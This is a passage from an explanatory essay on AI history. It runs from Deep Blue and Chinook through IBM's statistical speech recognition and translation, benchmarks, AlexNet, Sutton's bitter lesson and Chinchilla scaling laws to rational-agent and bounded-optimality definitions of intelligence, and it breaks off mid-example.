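Deep Blue's method of evaluating positions fits the legend even less well. Its chips recognised over 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400 in 1996. Shannon had mentioned the principle that rooks belong on open files, the columns with no pawns in the way. Deep Blue scored each file by whether an enemy pawn stood on it, what blocked or guarded it, whether the rook's own side had a pawn there, how many rooks were involved and how near the file was to the centre. A rook behind its own side's pawn still got about half the usual open-file bonus if the pawn might capture something and clear the file. Campbell and colleagues say this rule was critically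 important in the second game of the 1997 match.

After the 1996 defeat, the team decided the search was good enough and spent the vast majority of their time before the rematch designing, testing and tuning the new evaluation. Some of the new features corrected faults that had shown up against Kasparov or in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, whom IBM had hired as a consultant. In *The Last Human Champion?*, Chabris quotes Benjamin, who felt they had only scratched the surface of teaching the machine chess for the first match. Benjamin and other grandmasters also prepared about 4,000 opening positions by hand, and the team added a database of 700,000 grandmaster games.

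The two matches can't show how much the knowledge contributed, because the team also more than doubled the number of chips between them. Practice matches played by a smaller machine, Deep Blue Jr., give a slightly better comparison because it had 24 chips in both years, although the 1997 chips were a little faster. The 1996 version scored 2.5 points in six games against three grandmasters, and the 1997 version scored 3 in four games against two others. Ten games against different opponents are weak evidence, but the results fit the designers' belief that they should improve evaluation. The computer scientist Rich Sutton later used chess as evidence that computation beats built-in human knowledge, although Deep Blue had a lot of built-in knowledge as well as computation.

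Deep Blue contained much of what grandmasters know about chess, but it used this knowledge to score billions of positions, not to simulate a grandmaster's thinking.

Ensmenger also reports the criticism that Deep Blue was built specifically to beat Kasparov. This is partly fair, since the team drew on the first match against him when designing some of the new evaluation features. But according to Campbell and colleagues, none of the openings they had prepared specifically for him came up in the 1997 match.

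### Checkers and the end of the argument about strength

Arthur Samuel of IBM began work on a checkers program in the early 1950s. He wanted to study learning as well as build a strong player. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes how the program worked towards goals and subgoals and learned from its own wins and losses, much as people do.

Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta started their checkers program, Chinook, in 1989 and did not try to imitate human strategy. By 1994 it searched at least 19 plies ahead. It also had a table with the exact outcome of every position with eight or fewer pieces, about 444 billion positions.

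Chinook never beat the best human player in a completed match. Marion Tinsley, who won every tournament he entered from 1950 to 1994, defeated it in 1992 by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Tinsley withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness after six draws, making Chinook champion by forfeit, and died a few months later.

In 2007 Schaeffer's group announced that they had solved checkers: if both sides play perfectly from the starting position, the result is a draw. Mathematicians call this a weak solution because it does not give the right move in every possible position. By then their endgame table covered all positions with up to ten pieces, almost 40 trillion of them. The proof is a practical version of the method Shannon had thought hopeless for chess, working backwards from the end of the game. It remains out of reach for chess, which by his estimate has about 10⁴³ positions.

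No human or machine can do better than draw against the solution from the starting position, so by the standard of decision quality there is nothing left to improve there. But the solution does not explain how Tinsley found his moves.

### What the victory meant

McCarthy was unimpressed by Deep Blue's win. In a 1997 *Science* article quoted by Ensmenger, he compared computer chess to a version of genetics in which researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. They would have produced some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Twenty years earlier, he had likewise replied to Moravec that the field lacked ideas as well as computing power. Thompson, who had built one of the fast machines, wrote in 1990 that chess had failed as the drosophila of AI, and he hoped that Go would do better. The editors of the book in which he wrote this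 disagreed in their foreword, calling chess a fruitful way of investigating machine intelligence.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter drew a different conclusion. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said. He now believed that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Ensmenger presents this as a response to Deep Blue's victory, but the newspaper article he cites is from February 1996, when the machine had won one game and lost the match. That one win was enough to change Hofstadter's view of chess, but not of machines, so he took the second option Shannon had described and narrowed the idea of thinking.

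Some people saw the computer's search as a form of intelligence. Kasparov said after the 1996 match that the machine's enormous search had turned quantity into quality, and that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence in his opponent. Chabris, who reported Kasparov's remarks, argued that people had wrongly assumed intelligent thinking must resemble human thinking, and that the computer's style was equally valid for many problems.

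Simon defended Deep Blue as a selective and knowledgeable program. The designers' account supports him on both points, since the program searched some lines more deeply than others and evaluated positions using thousands of features. But he was applying a lower standard than he and Newell had set in 1958. They had asked for moves made for the right reasons, and Deep Blue chose which lines to search deeply only after searching every move to about twelve plies. McCarthy was asking whether the work had taught anyone much about intelligence, and he could be right that it had produced little science even if the machine was more than a blind searcher, as Simon argued.

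### Did tournaments lead research astray?

Ensmenger develops McCarthy's complaint into a historical argument. In his account, annual computer tournaments, numerical ratings and a $100,000 prize for beating the world champion rewarded whatever won games. Minimax suited this competition because it was simple to program and easy to adjust, and it got stronger with every new computer. Visible progress was especially valuable in the 1970s, after a critical British report led to cuts in AI funding. As a result, he argues, researchers neglected selective methods that might have applied more widely, and computer chess produced no new theories of human thought or computation.

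Good evidence supports the first part of this. The programmers of Blitz abandoned selection because it was losing them games, and two insiders, Mikhail Donskoy of the Soviet program Kaissa and Schaeffer of Chinook, wrote in 1989 that the field had unfortunately received such a powerful idea so early.

The claim that chess taught little is weaker. Marsland argued that the tournaments had taught AI researchers an unwelcome lesson, that fast search works where almost every method proposed by AI experts had failed. This is a real finding about intelligence, although not the kind Simon and Newell had been looking for. Schaeffer also names bioinformatics and optimisation as fields that have benefited from search-intensive methods. American Scientist repeats this without giving examples, so it is hard to know how much games contributed to those fields.

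Chess also taught psychologists a lot about people. Ensmenger describes research showing that human players rarely think more than a move or two ahead and rely heavily on perception and familiar patterns. In a footnote, he cites a count of more than 981 citations for Simon and Chase's 1973 paper on chess skill. The count doesn't prove the paper's theory right, but it suggests that psychologists used chess much as geneticists used the fruit fly. But chess did not fulfill the hope that the strongest program would also be the best theory of the human player.

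It is also unclear whether the tournaments held AI back. To show that they did, Ensmenger would need a neglected method that would have done better, and he does not identify a selective program that had begun to generalise beyond chess. He concedes that research on language and deductive reasoning, which had no such tournaments, had no comparable successes in the same period. Like Thompson, he reports hopes that Go would force researchers to find more general methods. Go did require more than alpha-beta, but AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the game, still relied on search.

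A narrower version of his claim is easier to accept. Tournaments scored programs only by their results, so a program that found a master's move got no extra credit for reasoning like a master. Anyone who still wanted to know how people play had to study human players.

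## Why did computation and data replace built-in human knowledge?

Search worked for chess because a program can generate every possible move from the rules. Nobody has comparable rules for speech. The sound of a word varies with the speaker and the surrounding words, and there is usually no pause between words. In the 1970s, a programmer could give the computer what linguists knew about speech or have it estimate from recordings which sounds go with which words. Most researchers began with linguistic knowledge and switched to estimation over about fifteen years. Researchers in translation and computer vision later also moved from built-in knowledge to estimation from data.

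### The contest of the 1970s

In 1971 Allen Newell, co-author of the General Problem Solver, chaired a study group on speech recognition. According to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, the group advised that programs should draw on many more kinds of knowledge, at six levels from the acoustic signal to the meaning of the sentence. The US defence research agency, now called DARPA, then funded a programme to build such systems. Within five years they were supposed to handle connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and get the meaning wrong less than 10 per cent of the time.

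Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built several of the systems. Hearsay combined semi-independent modules, each containing knowledge about one aspect of speech, to interpret a sentence. Dragon, which Baker built with his wife Janet when they were graduate students, represented every level of knowledge in the same way, as a network of states with a probability for each step from one state to the next. Harpy came out of a comparison between the two. Bruce Lowerre kept a network but dropped Dragon's transition probabilities, as he explains in his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976). Harpy followed only the few most promising paths at a time. It learned some pronunciations semi-automatically from recordings and used rules for how sounds change where two words meet.

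Harpy and a later version of Hearsay had the best overall results when the programme ended. Frederick Jelinek called Dragon clearly the best in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), but he had run a competing group at IBM that used similar methods to Dragon's, and he had persuaded the company to hire the Bakers. Neither side clearly won the contest, since Harpy combined ideas from both.

### IBM's statistical method

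By Jelinek's account, IBM worried that computers would become powerful enough for every purpose and that its business would disappear. Somebody suggested working on speech recognition because it would need a great deal of computing. IBM's speech recognition group started in 1972, and Jelinek took it over that summer.

He and his colleague Lalit Bahl had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages through unreliable channels. They imagined that a speaker's words W pass through a noisy channel and come out as a sound. The program has to recover the words by picking those that are most probable given the sound. By Bayes' rule, that probability equals P(sound given W) × P(W) ÷ P(sound). P(sound) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and choose the W that maximises P(sound given W) × P(W).

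Suppose the program has to decide between two phrases that sound almost alike. The probabilities here are invented.

| Words | P(sound given words) | P(words) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ice cream" | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.000002 |
| "I scream" | 0.03 | 0.000002 | 0.00000006 |

The sound fits "I scream" slightly better, but "ice cream" is 50 times as common, so its product is about 33 times as large and the program writes "ice cream". If the speaker has just said "whenever I see a spider", P(words) should change. If it becomes higher for "I scream", the program writes "I scream" instead, because that phrase also fits the sound better.

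The program learned the two probabilities separately. For P(sound given words), the group cut each recording into slices a hundredth of a second long and labelled each one with one of 200 acoustic symbols. They represented a word as a hidden Markov model, a chain of states that produces these symbols with certain probabilities. The states are hidden because the program receives only the symbols. Training adjusts the probabilities until the model fits the recordings as well as possible.

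P(words) needed what the group called a language model, a term they coined. One of their linguists, Stan Petrick, promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. They settled for trigrams, which predict each word from the two words before it. A 5,000-word vocabulary allows 125 billion different trigrams, and a text of 100 million words can contain fewer than one in a thousand of them. A program that gave unseen trigrams a probability of zero would get every one of them wrong, so the group blended three counts:

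estimate = λ₃ × (frequency after the last two words) + λ₂ × (frequency after the last word) + λ₁ × (overall frequency)

Suppose the training text never contains "spider I scream", but "scream" makes up one in 1,000 of the words that follow "I" and one in 10,000 of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on these three frequencies, the estimate is (0.6 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.0001) = 0.00031. Because the estimate is above zero, the program can still recognise the phrase.

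Trigrams are a poor theory of English, but *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* defends their use by distinguishing the claim that language is a Markov process from the decision to approximate it as one. The engineers could use the approximation without accepting the claim as a theory of language.

They did need text, which was scarce in digital form. Xiaochang Li, who studies the history of speech technology, writes in *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future* (Issues in Science and Technology) that during a federal antitrust case that ran from 1969 to 1982, IBM had a warehouse of keypunch operators copy more than 100,000 pages of witness testimony onto punched cards. The speech group reused this as a training corpus of about 100 million words. According to Green (2026), who reviewed Li's book *Divination Engines*, IBM adopted methods that needed large amounts of data before enough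 was available, and the methods then created a demand for it. In the usual account, the abundance of data came first.

Li argues that the group gave up simulating human decisions and aimed only to predict their results. Jelinek described the approach similarly in 1987, again using a comparison to flight. If a machine has to fly, he said, it does so as an airplane does, "not by flapping its wings".

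But the group was willing to use linguistic knowledge and kept whatever improved the results, though much of what linguists offered did not. Its systems used a pronouncing dictionary and modelled each speech sound according to its neighbours. Jelinek and his colleagues were "sure" that grammar would improve on trigrams, and in 1987 they commissioned a large collection of English sentences with the grammatical structure marked. They wanted quantity more than expert quality, so the annotators were intelligent native speakers rather than linguists. Adding parts of speech to the language model, however, did not help.

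### From speech to translation

In 1987 the IBM group began to treat translation as the same problem. To translate a French sentence F, the program picks the English sentence E that maximises P(F given E) × P(E). It works as if the French author had thought of the sentence in English and a noisy channel had turned it into French. Peter Brown and his colleagues estimated P(F given E) from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages, and P(E) from English text.

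American Scientist illustrates a simplified form of the method with the proverb *Chat échaudé craint l'eau froide*. The program collects every French sentence in the corpus that contains *chat* and looks for words that are unusually common in the English versions, where "cat" clearly stands out. *Craint* has several candidates, including "fears", "dreads" and "afraid". The program then uses the frequencies of short English word sequences to help choose among the candidates and arrange the words. In 2012 Google Translate, which worked on this principle, translated the proverb as "A scalded cat fears cold water".

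Statistical methods met more hostility in translation than in speech recognition. Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, recalls that the linguist Noam Chomsky had called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion in 1969, and that most experts agreed. When the IBM group submitted its first results to a conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer replied that the approach had been known to be mistaken since 1950 and that "the crude force of computers is not science". Green reports Li's explanation that engineers could ignore meaning while processing an acoustic signal, but meaning seemed to be the whole point of translation.

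The reviewer was wrong about what would work, and the method may not have been so unlike how people learn. American Scientist points out that children also pick up words and grammar from exposure to language, not from dictionaries and rules, so a statistical translator may be closer to them than a rule-based one. The resemblance is loose, since children don't learn from a parliament's paired transcripts. Still, a program can get its knowledge from people without imitating their steps, as IBM's translator did by relying entirely on what human translators had written.

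### Why funders wanted a score

Speech research had a poor reputation among funders. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs had compared it to schemes for turning water into gasoline. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces DARPA's answer to 1985, when programme manager Allen Sears had a small budget and needed to show what it achieved. He proposed a competition in which research groups would run their programs on recordings they had never processed, and the group whose program transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. All the groups had to share their methods.

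His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first round in 1987. A hidden Markov model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model won decisively. Reddy's group was already changing its approach, having developed Sphinx, which used hidden Markov models, in 1987.

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people for their history, including some of the DARPA managers and the engineers at BBN. They argue that the score settled a dispute that decades of debate had not. Researchers in the symbolic tradition had disagreed about what a good theory of intelligence should look like, whereas anyone could compare two error rates. Linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering", but a respectable theory did not improve a system's score. One speech researcher complained that the tests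 were like being back in first grade, and took part anyway because money was short.

This kind of shared test, with a fixed task, a dataset and a measure of success, is called a benchmark. Benchmarks spread through language research and computer vision in the 1990s. They were also biased toward statistical programs, which Li, quoted by Green, saw as not simply the most effective programs but "the type of systems that could be tested most effectively".

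Researchers risked tuning their programs to the tests and learning little of general use. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that statisticians recommend locking test data away, while machine learning researchers publish theirs online. According to the usual theory, this should have ruined the tests, but they led to real progress.

Until about 2012, no single method dominated machine learning. Koch and Peterson describe a period in which several statistical methods were about equally accurate but had different advantages. Some were easy to interpret, and others needed little data or came with mathematical guarantees. Neural networks were one of several families of methods and were not fashionable.

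### Vision in 2012

ImageNet was a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in which low-paid online workers had labelled the objects. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's.

AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image so that it can detect an ear or a wheel wherever it appears. The researcher Kunihiko Fukushima had developed the idea by about 1980 from findings about the visual cortex. AlexNet's structure was therefore modelled more closely on the brain than that of the methods it beat.

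Koch and Peterson say AlexNet had nearly the same design as a network Yann LeCun built in 1989 but was much larger, with 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000, and eight layers instead of three. They conclude that deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, won because it was best placed to exploit more data and faster chips, not because of a major intellectual advance. This is slightly overstated, because although most of AlexNet's ingredients were old, it also had simpler units that learned several times faster and a new technique to stop it from memorising its training examples.

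In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that neural networks took so long to work largely because the available hardware did not suit them. Researchers had discovered backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting the weights of a layered network, as early as 1963 and had rediscovered it twice by 1988. A neural network needs huge numbers of independent multiplications, which could be done at the same time. Ordinary processors carry out instructions one after another and pass all their data through a single channel to memory, which became a bottleneck. Companies built special machines for AI in the 1980s, but mostly for the logic-based languages LISP and Prolog.

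The hardware that sped up neural networks was designed for video games, not AI. Graphics processors (GPUs) perform many simple calculations at once, because a game has to work out the colour of every point on the screen. Koch and Peterson credit the computer scientist Andrew Ng and his students with showing in 2007 that GPUs could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. Hooker cites similar work from 2004.

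Hooker calls this a hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to correct weaknesses of convolutional networks. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about programs that generate text. Chip makers now optimise for the transformer, the design behind most language models, so other designs may be neglected even if they would do better in the long run.

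Hooker admits that such claims are hard to test, since we can't observe how research would have gone with different chips. Capsule networks were slow on GPUs, but this does not show that they would have succeeded on better-suited hardware. Her argument is more convincing about when an idea succeeds, because neural networks failed for decades on unsuitable hardware before suitable machines made them work.

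After 2012, methods that competed with neural networks made up a smaller share of the field. Koch and Peterson analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 and found that work on deep learning grew rapidly from 2013 while output on other methods stayed flat. They call the result a monoculture and partly blame benchmarks. If researchers need a record score to publish, their safest choice is to enlarge or adjust the model that already holds the record. In reviewing their work, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adds that larger models reliably score higher on such tests, which puts other methods at a disadvantage.

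### Sutton's bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton drew a general conclusion from these cases. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues roughly as follows:

1. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially.
2. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, and this helps at first.
3. In the long run such programs stop improving, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of methods that could use more computation.
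4. Search and learning go on improving as computation grows, and they produce the eventual breakthrough.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered. The lesson is bitter because people enjoy putting their own understanding into a machine and don't like to see general methods work better.

Rich Sutton's evidence in "The Bitter Lesson" is mixed. He says statistical methods beat human knowledge in the speech competition of the 1970s, but Harpy and Hearsay, which both relied on built-in knowledge, were ahead when the programme ended. The DARPA speech tests of 1987 and 1988 support him much better. He credits massive search for the success of computer chess, although Deep Blue also had thousands of hand-designed features.

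The benefits of more computation can also take decades to arrive. Sutton writes that massively more computation becomes available in slightly longer than a typical research project, but it took 23 years to get from LeCun's network to AlexNet, and about twenty for hidden Markov models, which date from the 1960s, to succeed in speech recognition. A researcher who wanted a working system in 1975 had good reason to use what people knew.

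Sutton also chose fields in which success is easy to score and examples are plentiful or, as in games, easy to generate. Search and learning need these conditions, so his cases are weaker evidence about problems where it is hard to judge whether an answer is good.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in an essay, *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, and that making a network learn to do this would take far more computation. Every successful network has an architecture that somebody worked out, so in his view human ingenuity had moved into designing the architecture. Brooks also objected that people learn from far fewer examples than networks do, and that the growth in computing power was slowing.

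Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16×16 Words*, later tested this point about architecture by cutting pictures into patches and giving them to a transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. When they trained it on ImageNet alone, it did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. When they trained it first on up to 300 million images, it matched or beat the best of them. Sutton would predict this result. It is also consistent with Brooks's point that built-in knowledge reduces the amount of data needed, which matters where such large datasets aren't available.

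Brooks's wider claim, that human design has moved rather than vanished, has held up better. People designed the transformer too. They also supply most of the data, including the labels in ImageNet, the parliamentary translations and the text that language models learn from. And they choose the objective, such as making a speech recogniser's output match a human transcript. Sutton is right that researchers have largely stopped writing rules based on how they believe they think, but human knowledge in the form of examples has become more important.

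### What scaling laws predict

Sutton gave no figures for how much a given amount of computation buys. For language models, a scaling law does, by relating a model's error to its size, its training data and the computation used. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula:

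L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. At a loss of 1.94, the model gives the correct token a probability of e^–1.94, or about 14 per cent, taken as a geometric mean over the text. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. The other terms shrink as the model and its data grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

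Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP). For each token, training uses roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Some laws now use the total number of operations as a threshold.

DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A hundredfold increase in computation would allow ten times the parameters and ten times the text. The second and third terms would then fall to 0.038 and 0.086, giving a predicted loss of about 1.81. The next hundredfold increase would lower the predicted loss by only about 0.06.

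The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used nearly as much computation as Chinchilla, but had four times the parameters and trained on about a fifth of the text. Its predicted loss is 1.99, higher than Chinchilla's, and Chinchilla also did better on most tests.

Besiroglu and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, 2024) recovered the data points from one of the original graphs and could not reproduce the fit. They also found that the published margins of error were far too narrow for the number of models trained. Their fitted values were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With the unrounded values, Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 1.97, and a hundredfold increase in computation lowers it to about 1.89.

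| | Loss at 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Loss with 100 times more | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

In both fits, a hundredfold increase removes half or slightly more of the reducible loss, but the fits give different estimates of how much reducible loss there was. Both are based on models much smaller than the ones people now want to predict, so the right-hand columns are extrapolations.

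### Why lower loss is not a particular ability

A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 raises the typical probability of the correct token from 14 to 16 per cent. Such a small change can accompany a large improvement in a particular skill, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and most tokens have little to do with that skill. Algebra, for example, makes up a small part of the text, so a model could become much better at it with hardly any change in its average loss. A model could also lower its loss by getting better at predicting the spelling mistakes in online comments.

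The way researchers score a task can also make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of a problem right. If it succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, it solves about 35 per cent of the problems. At 99 per cent per step, it solves about 90 per cent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported leaps arise in this way. The leap can still matter in practice, since a user usually needs the whole problem solved, and a scaling law for loss does little to predict when that will happen.

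### Computation after pretraining

Pretraining will eventually run short of human text. A hundredfold increase in computation over Chinchilla's would need ten times its text, or 14 trillion tokens, and another hundredfold increase would need 140 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch also found that the computation used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, a rate that gives a hundredfold increase in about three years.

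Developers have therefore looked for other ways to use computation. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and a program scores the results. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a language model trained this way on problems with checkable answers, without worked human solutions to copy. The model began to write much longer chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before an answer, and its success rate on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Having the model answer each question 64 times and taking the most common answer raised the rate to 86.7 per cent, using more computation at answer time but no further training.

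This change makes the size of a training run a less complete guide to a model's ability. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, because the company was getting more from the stages after pretraining.

Reinforcement learning also shows signs of diminishing returns. Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, used OpenAI's published charts for one of its reasoning models to estimate that reinforcement learning needed about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100 times more at answer time. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments and found that performance follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. Some design choices moved the ceiling, while others changed only how quickly a model approached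 it. So human design still affects how much computation can improve a model, as Brooks argued.

Each method improves less with each additional unit of computation, but this doesn't show that AI as a whole is slowing down. Developers have kept increasing the computation and adding new ways to use it. The fitted curves also describe particular methods, so they can't be used to predict the next one.

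*The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, 2026) argues that early programs reasoned with explicit symbols because their computers could hold only a simplified picture of the world, and reasoning made up for what the picture left out. Similarly, drivers rely on a traffic light because they cannot track every vehicle at the junction. Self-driving cars that could do so would not need the light, though pedestrians still would. Sun expects explicit reasoning to matter less inside machines as their learned models become richer. Yet some of the richest learned models improved markedly when they began to write out their reasoning step by step. Sun could reply that sentences are not formal logic, and that the model learned to produce them. But these written steps resemble the ones Newell and Simon collected from their student to study how he thought.

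## What does it mean to define intelligence as decision quality?

Deep Blue searched through moves, IBM's speech recogniser compared probabilities, and DeepSeek's model wrote out its reasoning before answering. A definition of intelligence that covers all three can't depend on the method. John McCarthy, the first author of the Dartmouth proposal, eventually gave such a definition.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes John McCarthy's early description of the field as the attempt to build machines whose behaviour "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Marvin Minsky, who also proposed the Dartmouth workshop, similarly spoke of things that would require intelligence if people did them. Both descriptions identify intelligent behaviour by comparison with people and avoid the question of whether real thought lies behind it.

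McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined intelligence without reference to people, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The phrase "computational part" excludes strength and money, which also help people to achieve goals but don't make them more intelligent. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), he objected when his interviewer spoke of using computers to "imitate" intelligence, and related intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether the thing doing them is "human, or a Martian, or a mechanism".

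McCarthy still cared about how a machine gets its results. He thought nobody yet had a solid definition of intelligence that made no reference to people, because nobody could say in general which kinds of computation should be called intelligent. He also thought that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to match people, its designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. On this view, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second partly because its designers did not understand how to play chess as well with less computation.

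### The rational agent

Russell and Norvig turned the idea into an exact standard in their textbook. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a later edition, defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. A performance measure scores the effects on the surroundings. A rational agent chooses the actions it expects to score best, given everything it has perceived so far and whatever knowledge its designers built in.

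The standard applies to the agent's choices, not to the program that produces them. In principle, an observer could write a table of what the agent does after every possible history of perceptions. Two agents with the same table are equally rational, even if one reasons in words and the other looks up its answers.

Whether an agent is rational also depends on the performance measure. Russell and Norvig imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that cleans two squares of floor for 1,000 time steps and earns a point per step for each clean square. It sucks up any dirt it finds and otherwise moves to the other square. Once both squares are clean, it keeps moving back and forth, but it loses no points for this, so it is rational and collects nearly 2,000 points. If it lost a point for every move, the same behaviour would earn only about 1,000, and a rational robot would stop once the floor was clean.

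The usual way to write the rule is in terms of expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

Suppose a navigation program has to get a passenger to the airport. The motorway takes 20 minutes if it is clear, which has a probability of 0.8, and 70 minutes if there has been an accident. The back road always takes 35 minutes. If the objective is to keep the journey short, the program compares the expected times. The motorway takes (0.8 × 20) + (0.2 × 70) = 30 minutes on average, so the program chooses it.

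Now suppose the passenger will miss a flight unless she arrives within 40 minutes. If catching the flight is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, the motorway's expected utility is 0.8 and the back road's is 1. The program should now take the back road, although the roads have not changed.

The rule can also include gathering information before acting. A program whose goal is a short journey and that can check the traffic first will take the motorway when it is clear and the back road when it is not, for an average of (0.8 × 20) + (0.2 × 35) = 23 minutes. The check saves seven minutes on average, so it is worth making if it takes less than that.

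Russell applied this idea of intelligence to the risks of AI in a 2014 comment on the website Edge. He wrote that the main worry was not "spooky emergent consciousness" but "the ability to make high-quality decisions", a statement later quoted by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. He measured a decision's quality by its expected utility, under a utility function that a human designer presumably specifies. A machine could therefore be dangerous without feeling anything or resembling a person. He added that better decision-making, whatever the utility function, had always been the mainstream goal of AI research.

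### How good is the comparison with flight?

Russell and Norvig, Moravec and Jelinek all compared AI with flight. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford worked the comparison out most fully in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), which points out that copying birds was sensible at first. Nobody knew how birds stayed up, so inventors copied as much as they could, including flapping wings and even beaks, to find out which parts mattered.

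Aircraft builders made progress when they stopped defining their goals in terms of birds. The Wright brothers solved the problems of engine power for a given weight, lift, sideways stability and steering one at a time, using devices unlike birds, such as box kites and launching catapults. Experiments with artificial wings also led to the idea of the airfoil, the wing section that produces lift. Bird wings are too complicated and flexible for people to have discovered the idea by studying them, but anyone who knows the theory can recognise an airfoil in a gull's wing. Ford (2019) used this example to argue that the same laws of thought apply to people and machines, just as the laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing.

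An aeroplane can fly at three times the speed of sound, but Hayes and Ford doubted that one would ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. They expected machines, likewise, to be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and thought this was a reason to stop using the Turing test as a goal. In their view, a program that truly resembled a person would be nearly useless, because there are already many people.

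This account simplifies the history. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, Brooks writes that the Wrights drew heavily on the gliding experiments of Otto Lilienthal, whose 1889 book presented bird flight as the basis of aviation. Wilbur Wright also noticed that birds roll by changing the angle of their wing tips. Aircraft designers still study birds, and Brooks suggests that imitating them a little more might be useful, since people cannot yet take off quietly from the ground and perch in a tree.

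Hayes and Ford also mention Lilienthal's birdlike wings and the inspiration engineers still take from birds, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Their comparison supports the claim that a machine need not copy people, but not the stronger claim that studying people is a waste of time. The comparison is also weak because aeronautical engineers have a theory that predicts how much lift a new wing will produce. Expected utility is a standard for judging a decision, more like "carry passengers safely across the Atlantic" than a theory of lift. McCarthy's complaint that nobody could say which computations are intelligent amounts to saying that AI lacked a theory comparable to aerodynamics.

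### Why no machine can follow the rule exactly

To maximise expected utility exactly, a program would have to consider every sequence of actions and every outcome that might follow. This is infeasible even in chess, which has known rules and no element of chance, because there are about 10¹²⁰ possible lines of play, as Shannon estimated. Outside games, the program must also work out the probabilities from everything it has perceived, which can be just as laborious. It must also decide in time, since even a perfect choice of route is useless after the flight has left.

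A program could try to calculate whether further thought is worthwhile. But this calculation also takes time, so the program would have to decide whether to make it, and so on without end.

Russell solved this by applying the standard to whole programs instead of single actions. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), he and Devika Subramanian call a program bounded optimal if no other program that the same machine can run has a higher expected utility in the same surroundings, so the time a program spends computing counts as part of its behaviour. For the airport journey, suppose the passenger's phone can run three programs, and their users want the shortest total time.

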